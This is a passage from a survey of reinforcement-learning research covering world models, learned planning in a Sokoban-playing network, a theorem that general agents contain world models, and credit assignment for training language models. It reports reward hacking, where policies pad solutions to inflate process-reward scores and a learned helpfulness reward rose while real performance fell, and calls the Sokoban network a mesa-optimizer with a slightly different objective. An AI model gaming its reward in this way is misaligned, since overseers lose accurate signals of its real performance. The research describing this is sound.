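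Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, argue that a world model should simulate every possibility an agent could act on, across physical and social situations, and that its training loss should be tied to real observations. A model like MuZero's would fall short of this standard, since it can leave out anything unrelated to its reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already argued against reconstructing observations, because it uses most of a model's capacity on detail that may be irrelevant, and because planning pixel by pixel is impractical in large problems. Chelu and colleagues place the two approaches at opposite ends of a spectrum, from models that predict the environment to models learned purely for the planner's use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls MuZero "not just a world model" but a decision-making system that learns an abstract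 one.

LeCun has argued for a position between these, in which a model predicts abstract representations of the world instead of pixels. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, argues that planning with a world model generalises better than learning a policy directly. This is more optimistic than the results of Hamrick and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues agree that errors accumulate over long tasks. In their system, one model proposes nearby states that the agent could reach, and another works out the actions needed to get there. The system performed 135% better than planning with a single model in navigation and object-handling tasks.

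The Dreamer 4 paper argues that video simulators such as Google's Genie 3 produce varied scenes but still struggle with precise object interactions, which limits their use for training agents. In the paper's test of several Minecraft models, a person attempted 16 tasks inside each one and completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in Oasis, the best competitor. Oasis often added large structures after the person had placed only a few blocks. Realistic images alone are therefore a poor test of a model meant for choosing actions, because it also has to predict what the agent's actions will change.

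Some researchers now use the term "world model" for a language model that describes in words what a computer program would do next. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested one such method, WebDreamer, which predicts the results of three candidate actions, scores them and carries out the best. The benefit was small when the agents already had tutorials for their tasks. The same language model both proposed the actions and simulated their results, so the simulations may have added little that the agent couldn't already use.

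## Sokoban: planning in a network that was given no model

MuZero and Dreamer were built with a component that predicts what will happen next. The agent in this section has no such component, and its training never rewards it for predicting the next state. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets.

The player can push a box but can't pull it. If a box ends up in a corner that isn't a target, it stays there, and the player can no longer finish the level but can keep moving until time runs out. The push that put it there may come a hundred moves before the episode ends, and it may have looked like progress. In most mazes an agent can recover from a wrong turn by walking back, but in Sokoban it has to recognise a bad push before making it. Memorising moves doesn't help much, because researchers test agents on levels the agents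 have never seen.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, on 900,000 four-box levels. Its memory is a grid with the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over between ticks and between moves. A shortcut also combines information from the whole board, so distant squares can affect each other quickly.

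The agent learned through ordinary actor-critic training. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every move.

After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels. An agent that simulated rollouts with an explicit model solved 84%, and two networks whose structure copied a planning algorithm solved 56% and 57%. With seven boxes, more than it had trained on, the DRC agent's success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with a reported 34% for the agent with the explicit model.

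Guez and colleagues then held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This gave the network more ticks but no new information, and the agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the network and measured a gain of 4.7% from six such "thinking steps". Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

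Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone. Their evidence fits planning, but a complicated set of learned habits might also perform better with a few more ticks. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would store two facts about each square:

- The agent's approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
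- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory at an earlier moment. A linear probe gives each of the five possible labels a score

score for label k = w_k · g

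where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square and w_k is a list of 32 weights. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Such a probe has only 160 weights, which leaves it little room to solve the puzzle by itself. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the network's memory.

They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it predicts that label. Most squares are labelled "never", so they averaged F1 over the five labels to stop a probe from scoring well by always predicting "never". The table shows the results at the best layer.

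| Input to the probe | Agent's approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3-by-3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3-by-3 patch of the network's memory | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The single-square baseline was bound to do badly, since one square of the board doesn't contain enough information to predict a box's route. Using the larger patch doubled the baseline's score but barely improved the probe on the network's memory, so the network must store its prediction for a square at that square's own position.

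Together, the predictions form a map of arrows, usually with connected routes from boxes to targets. The network doesn't seem to store its plan as a numbered list of moves. When Bush and colleagues trained larger probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, the probes did only slightly better when given the network's memory than when given the board.

The map improves as the network gets more time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The F1 score for both facts rose over those ticks in all three layers.

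To check that the agent was using this time to look further ahead, they built levels with a trap. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target looks good but blocks the corridor for the rest of the level. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. In the longest corridors, the map first showed the agent pushing the box straight into the entrance. Arrows then spread back from the far end, and when they reached the entrance, the agent's planned push changed direction. The time needed grew with the length of the corridor, which a general benefit from extra computation wouldn't explain.

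Bush and colleagues also looked at when the map appeared in training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million, trained new probes on each copy, and counted how many extra medium levels the copy solved when given five thinking steps. The copies with accurate maps were the ones that benefited reliably from thinking time. This correlation doesn't show that the agent uses the map, because many abilities improve together early in training.

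### Changing the plan

The test for that is to alter the map and see whether the agent's behaviour follows. The probe's weights for a label, w_k, point in the direction in which the memory has to change for the probe to predict that label more strongly. Bush and colleagues therefore added these weights to the memory at chosen squares:

g ← g + w_k

They did this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in 200 others where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random vectors of similar size.

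| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes at the last layer is the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there. For the agent's own path at that layer, the success rate of random vectors had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five sets, so some sets must have worked quite often. Disturbing the squares on the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it.

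Bush and colleagues also made the agent choose better routes, which is more impressive than making it choose worse ones. They used 200 levels with a trap like the one described above, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps. Adding the right arrow at the corridor entrance, or to the box beside it, let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. Altering the map had a similar effect to giving the agent extra time, which is hard to explain if the map is only a by-product of the decision.

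These levels were all simple and handmade. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on about 24,000 cases from ordinary hard levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed what the agent did in 49.3% of cases on average. The agent often did not follow a change that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own direction, it was only 20.7%. The box map therefore has a strong influence even in hard levels, while the agent's own path seems to depend largely on where it plans to push the boxes.

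### How the network builds a plan

Bush and colleagues watched the map change from tick to tick and saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. Several routes grew at once. Sometimes the map showed two boxes going to the same target, and a few ticks later it showed one of them going to a different target. This resembles bidirectional search, which suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

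In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how this happens from the network's weights, without needing probes. The network has 3 × 32 = 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. Of these, 20 show where boxes will move in a particular direction, 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Most of the rest hold the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

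Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second box's direction until the first box has crossed, and then a short-term channel holds it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing what those channels carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recalculate what it could from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

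The network builds routes with small sets of weights called kernels, each of which covers a square and its neighbours. A simplified equation for boxes moving along a single row shows the main steps. Let R(x) be the activation for pushing a box right from square x, and D(x) the activation for pushing it down from the same square. After one update,

R′(x) = f[a·R(x − 1) + a·R(x + 1) − b·D(x) + c(x)]

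where a and b are positive weights and f keeps the result within limits. The term c(x) comes from the board. It is positive near boxes and targets, which starts the routes, and negative at walls and other places where a route has to stop.

The first term extends a route forward and the second extends it backward. Suppose a box on square 1 has to reach a target on square 6, so the agent must push it right from each of squares 1 to 5. The board activates squares 1 and 5 at the start. If routes grow by one square per update, squares 2 and 4 become active after one update and square 3 after two. Growing the route only forward from the box would take four updates. Other kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so routes go straight where possible.

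The same kernels remove bad routes. If a route runs into an obstacle, its last square gets a negative activation, which the backward kernel passes to the square before it. Repeating this step erases the route backward from its far end until another route can take its place. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, as in the term −b·D(x), and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two competing directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

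This resembles the credit assignment in the earlier sections, but it happens in the network's activity instead of its weights. In the A, B, C chain, the value of the reward moved back one state per episode. Here, information about a target or an obstacle moves back along a possible route within a few ticks, before the agent has pushed anything. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to action values because the activations reflect how good it would be to push in a given direction from a given square.

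The comparison isn't exact, because the activations don't shrink as a route gets longer, even though the training reward penalised every move. The agent prefers short routes mainly because they connect first and then suppress competing routes. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They argue that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, and that what it optimises differs slightly from its training reward. The difference is harmless here because the agent usually takes the short route.

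### Pacing to gain time

The agent also learned to give itself extra time to compute. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, although every move lowered its score by 0.1 points in their version of the game. They found 13,702 of these cycles on the medium levels, and most began in the first five moves.

Several results suggest that most of the circling wasn't accidental, though some of it could have been. The agent's plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced much of its circling with standing still.

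Training has to credit pacing for a benefit that comes much later. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward of 10 for finishing 30 moves later is worth about 4. Two moves of pacing lose the agent about 0.2 and also delay the reward, reducing its value to about 3.8. Ignoring the other rewards, an agent with a 70% chance of finishing the level would gain from pacing only if this raised its chance to about 80%. The policy gradient compares only the returns, so it doesn't need to represent why pacing helps. Jensen and colleagues' maze agent also learned when to spend time thinking, but it had been given a rollout action for this, while the Sokoban agent had only its ordinary moves.

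### World model or learned heuristic

The DRC agent clearly meets two of the three requirements for planning, since it forms plans and they guide its actions. It is less clear whether it evaluates them by predicting their consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the usual sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan or any sign of several plans existing at once, and the thinking time a level needed didn't match the amount of work it took a standard search algorithm.

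Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues weakens that last point, because it shows that competing routes are active at the same time and that a mechanism chooses between them. But this mechanism compares pieces of routes at a particular square, not complete solutions. The network evaluates a route mainly by whether it connects a box to a target without hitting an obstacle.

The kernels contain part of a world model. The kernel for pushing right encodes that the box moves one square right, and the negative activations at walls encode which moves are impossible. Bush and colleagues call this an implicit model of the environment. It is much narrower than MuZero's model, and the map of arrows doesn't represent the whole board after each push.

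The network also relies on rules of thumb, such as going straight when possible and taking whichever route connects first. That doesn't rule out planning, since MuZero's search uses learned preferences too. A better test is whether the method still works in situations unlike those in training. Bush and colleagues found that the network formed routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels with no agent. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old one. Sutton's maze agents without an exploration bonus had the same weakness, but unlike the Sokoban agent, they couldn't see the new opening. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network stops searching once it has a complete route.

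Board size is a more serious limit. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output layers, which only accept boards of the original size, so that they could test it on larger levels. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were bigger in both dimensions, and some of those it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels. On simple zigzag levels it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed beyond that, however much time it had to compute. In the 2025 study, the researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to go further. They scaled the kernels that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, which kept long routes from fading, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. The network had therefore learned a method that works on much larger boards than it can reliably solve with its original weights.

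### Beyond grids

The DRC's design helps it a great deal. Sokoban is played on a grid where each push affects only neighbouring squares, and the network's memory is also a grid whose squares exchange information with their neighbours. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with an ordinary LSTM, a recurrent network with no spatial layout, the share of levels solved fell from 99% to 74%. The LSTM also gained nothing from thinking steps.

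The repeated ticks matter less. Bush and colleagues found similar maps in a DRC network with nine layers and only one tick per move, and in a ResNet, a network with no memory between moves. In the ResNet, the map of box pushes became more accurate over roughly the first ten layers, so the layers seem to partly replace the DRC's ticks. But like the DRC, the ResNet processes the board square by square. Bush and colleagues also have some preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man game, but that game is played on a grid too.

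Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found something comparable in a task without a grid in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018). They used the two-step task, which psychologists designed to separate model-free from model-based choice. The player chooses between options A and B. A usually leads to one state and B to another, but occasionally each leads to the other's state. One state is more likely to give a reward, and which one it is changes from time to time.

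Suppose the player chooses A, lands by chance in the state that usually follows B, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner switches to B, which leads to the rewarded state more reliably. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM with a model-free method and froze its weights. The network then behaved like the model-based learner. Model-free training can therefore produce a network that takes the structure of a task into account. However, the evidence is behavioural, like that of Guez and colleagues, and the task is so short that a network could learn a rule such as "switch after a reward that followed an unusual transition" without forming or comparing any plans.

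In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied how the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, chose moves without any search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the network's activity on the squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. Bush and colleagues point out that this is evidence of look-ahead and not of a broader ability to plan. Leela's network had also learned from the results of tree searches, so its training wasn't model-free, and it has a separate representation for each square of the board.

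None of these cases combines a general-purpose network, model-free training, a varied environment and direct evidence of a plan that guides behaviour. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

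## A theorem: agents competent at long-horizon goals contain a world model

The evidence of planning in Sokoban came from looking inside particular networks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a result that doesn't depend on what is inside the agent. Any agent that does well enough at a wide range of long tasks contains a model of its environment, in the sense that its choices reveal what its actions are likely to do. The paper's original title was *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer to what it proves.

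### Goals, depth and regret

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards or a discount factor. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state. A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability P(s′|s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Suppose a cleaning robot driving up a slippery ramp reaches the top 70% of the time and slides back otherwise. The probability of moving from the bottom to the top when it takes that action is then 0.7.

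The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has depth 3. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order.

The agent receives a goal and tries to achieve it. Richens and colleagues don't require it to be perfect, only to have bounded regret, which means that it can't fall too far short of the best possible agent:

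chance of success ≥ (1 − ε) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time and ε = 0.1, this robot must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The requirement applies to every goal up to some depth d. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate each transition probability p with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − ε))]

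For the ramp, with ε = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 at depth 21, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 401. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this bound. The bound is less sensitive to competence. At depth 101 it is 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one with ε = 0.5. It is 0.20 even at ε = 0.9, where the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

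### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. To find the ramp's probability, a researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It turns left first, and then gets up the ramp at most r times in n tries.
- It turns right first, and then gets up the ramp more than r times in n tries.

The first turn shows which alternative the robot has chosen. It can always return to the bottom of the ramp and has no deadline, so under the best possible policy its chance of success depends only on the ramp. The researcher repeats the question for different values of r and looks only at the first action each time, so the robot never has to attempt the ramp. With n = 10 and a probability of 0.7, the chances are:

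| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Ideal agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The ideal agent switches at r = 7, the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues subtract a half and divide by n, which gives an estimate of 0.65. Any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten tries can't give a much more precise estimate. With 100 tries, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Each try adds two sub-goals (one for getting to the ramp and one for the outcome), so n tries require a goal of depth 2n + 1.

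An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but only when the two chances are close. With ε = 0.1, the robot still has to switch at 7, because every other choice in the table would lower its chance of success too much. With ε = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

In a simpler version, the agent chooses between trying for a run of successes and trying for a run of failures. An ideal agent would rather try for three successes in a row (0.7³ = 0.34) than for one failure (0.3), but it would rather try for one failure than for four successes (0.7⁴ = 0.24). These two choices show that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proved that goals of this kind are enough to recover the whole model, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log d)/d. The theorem then demands considerably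 less of the agent, because the original goals allow a huge number of alternatives, such as the 1,024 ways that ten tries at the ramp can turn out.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

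| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the procedure worked well for agents with enough experience. Using goals deeper than 100 hardly improved the results. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. The remaining error therefore probably comes from what the agents had learned rather than from the procedure.

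These agents were model-based, although the extraction procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model, not whether model-free training produces one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, tested that with agents trained by a form of Q-learning. Their method needs the agent's action values as well as its choices. In a maze, the value of a move shows how far the next square is from the goal, but not which square it is, because several can be equally far away. Values for several goals narrow it down, much as distances from several landmarks fix a position on a map. Each goal g adds an equation, summed over the possible next states:

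q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a)·[r(s′, g) + γ·v(s′, g)]

Letcher and colleagues fitted a candidate model P to these equations. They trained one agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its action values were inaccurate, but the model extracted from them was very accurate. Policies trained inside this model were nearly optimal even at reaching a particular joint velocity, which had never been one of the agent's goals.

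Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. That is right if it means that a general agent will contain a model, but model-free training may still produce such an agent.

### Why the horizon matters

A companion theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve at the next step. These agents need to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. If the ramp works 70% of the time and a lift 40%, a robot that has to be upstairs at the next step takes the ramp. It would do the same if the figures were 90% and 10%.

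Richens and colleagues proved that a perfect myopic agent's choices don't narrow down the value of any individual transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any value from 0 to 1. A myopic agent might still contain a world model, but it doesn't need one.

The myopic agent can handle any set of target states, so the variety of its goals doesn't explain the difference. Over several tries, the best choice depends on how large a probability is, and with more tries, the agent's choices reveal smaller differences in that probability. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0 would be myopic in this sense, because only the immediate reward would count.

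A long horizon isn't enough if the agent has only one task. A LessWrong post on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment considers agents that maximise a single reward function, over any horizon. For someone who starts out knowing nothing about the environment, learning the optimal policy provides

number of states × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one narrow task without containing a complete model, just as MuZero's model can leave out whatever doesn't affect its score.

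### Limits and objections

The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The procedure would recover the same probabilities from a lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and every history, although such a table never predicts anything. A neural network's choices depend on its internal activity, so the information must be there in some form, but a researcher may not be able to find it. Bush and colleagues had to alter the Sokoban network's plans to show that the plans guided its moves. The robot arm's action values contained the information needed to reach a target velocity, but Letcher and colleagues had to extract the model and train new policies to use that information.

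The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes extended it to agents that see only part of the state and choose actions partly at random, provided that ε is below 0.5. However, the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, when every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without having any information about the hidden states. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead recover a model of the observations, assuming that the environment regularly resets.

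Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent can be equally reliable at goals of every depth. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed any fixed regret bound at some depth, because small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best one to achieve each sub-goal is less than 1% as likely to achieve 500 in a row. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed depth, but asking about deeper goals won't necessarily make the error bound smaller.

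Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In a maze with 625 squares, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed. For transitions that pass, they proved a tighter error bound, which in one comparison was 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31. But the test requires a good estimate of the true probability in advance, so it is more useful for auditing an agent in a familiar environment than for learning about an unfamiliar one.

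### The goal is an input

The extraction procedure works only if the agent pursues the goals that the researcher gives it. Planning derives actions from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and observed behaviour, and Richens and colleagues infer the model from the goal and the behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that many combinations of model and goal fit the same behaviour, so someone who sees only the behaviour can't tell them apart without further assumptions. For example, a robot that avoids the ramp may have learned that the ramp rarely works, or it may be trying to get somewhere else.

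Knowing an agent's world model wouldn't settle what its goal is either. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One agent learned to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain velocities. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the car's true dynamics. Two agents can therefore have almost the same world model but different goals, and the theorem doesn't determine which goal a trained agent will pursue.

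## Language models: one reward for thousands of tokens

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This is an unusually simple decision process. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. When developers train a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, they often let it write out its reasoning and check only the final answer. Thousands of tokens then share a single reward of 1 or 0.

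*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the right answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO applies each answer's number to every token in that answer. In the right answer, a token that restates the question gets the same +1.73 as the token that starts the decisive step. If a wrong answer contains nine correct steps and one slip, the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58.

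If a fraction p of the answers is right, the formula gives each right answer an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). A single right answer out of 16 therefore gets +3.87, and the 15 wrong ones get −0.26 each. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that discards such groups of answers.

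The group's mean reward estimates the value of the starting state, which is the model's chance of answering the question correctly. Actor-critic training would update that estimate as the answer progressed. GRPO keeps the initial estimate throughout, which avoids the need to train a critic about the same size as the model. *DeepSeekMath* adds that a critic is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward.

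*From Reasoning to Agentic* surveys 47 credit assignment methods for language models, published from 2024 to early 2026. It estimates that a reasoning answer takes about 500 tokens for school mathematics and over 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that browse the web or write software can take more than 100 turns and use 100,000 to a million tokens. A turn is a message or tool call and the environment's response. In one software-engineering test, the average run had 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong tool call on turn 3 of a failed run gets the same blame as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it.

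### Valuing an unfinished answer

The traditional remedy is a learned critic, as in PPO. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested such a critic on mathematical reasoning in *VinePPO*. To estimate the true value of an unfinished solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and counted how often it got the right answer. They then had the critic rank five possible next steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance at ranking the best one highest. It also became less accurate towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps look less like its training data.

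This critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, so it was well trained by the usual statistical measure. Its estimates probably distinguished easy questions from hard ones, but not good steps from bad ones. By contrast, TD-Gammon's values were inaccurate but ranked moves reliably.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with restarts. At the end of each reasoning step, the model writes nine separate completions from that point, and the share that are right becomes the value. The advantage of a step is the change in value across it:

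A(step) = value after the step − value before it

If three of nine completions sampled from just before a step succeed, and eight of nine sampled from just after it succeed, the step gets a credit of 5/9, or about +0.56. If routine algebra follows and the share stays at eight of nine, the algebra gets zero. This credit is the temporal-difference error without discounting, with values estimated by sampling instead of predicted by a network. Restarting from a step is easy because feeding the partial text back to the model restores the state exactly.

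VinePPO scored higher than PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But it needed so many fewer updates that it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. An estimate from nine completions is still rough. When the true value is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17, so a single estimate is enough to detect a decisive step but not a slightly helpful one.

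A process reward model learns to score steps so that the trainer doesn't have to restart from each one. Math-Shepherd, an early example in the survey, gets its training labels from restarts, marking a step as correct if enough completions from that step reach the right answer. AgentPRM, a version for agents, learns the scores by temporal differences instead. Its developers reported that this took about an eighth as many samples as training on labels from restarts.

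The policy can learn to raise its score without solving the problem. Suppose a solution has three sound steps that score 0.9 each and a fatal error that scores 0.1. Its total of 2.8 beats the 1.8 of a correct solution in two steps, so the policy can gain reward by adding unnecessary steps. A method called PURE instead scores a solution by its worst step, which gives the flawed solution 0.1 and the correct one 0.9. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that models tend to exploit them in large-scale training. When the company trained a model with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell.

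### Credit for an agent's turns

Restarts are harder for agents. Returning to turn 40 of a web task may mean rebuilding a browser session on a site that has since changed. Several methods therefore use only attempts the agent has already made.

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, finds states that several attempts at the same task passed through. If three attempts reach the same search page and click on different products, GiGPO compares the three clicks by how each attempt turned out. This gives credit to single turns without a critic, but only where attempts share a state. CARL, another method in the survey, updates the model only on turns where the model's choice of action was uncertain. Its developers reported 72% fewer updates with no loss of performance, which suggests that most turns in a run hardly matter.

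*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hindsight ratio from the key-and-door section, which compares an action's probability given the outcome with its probability beforehand. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. HCAPO combines this step-level signal with the usual GRPO advantage. The extra scoring took only 8.3% of training time because the model generates no new text during it. On a simulated shopping site, agents trained with HCAPO learned to finish in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

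HCAPO departs from the original formula by dividing an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability in the same attempt, instead of by the action's own earlier probability. If that average is 0.8, an obvious action with a probability of 0.95 both before and in hindsight gets a ratio of 0.95/0.8 = 1.19, when it should get 1. A decisive choice whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, when it should get 2. The method can therefore favour predictable actions over important ones.

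Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to calculate the ratio without asking the model. If each action always leads to the same next state, and success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule reduces it to

h(a|s, success) / π(a|s) = P(success|s′) / P(success|s)

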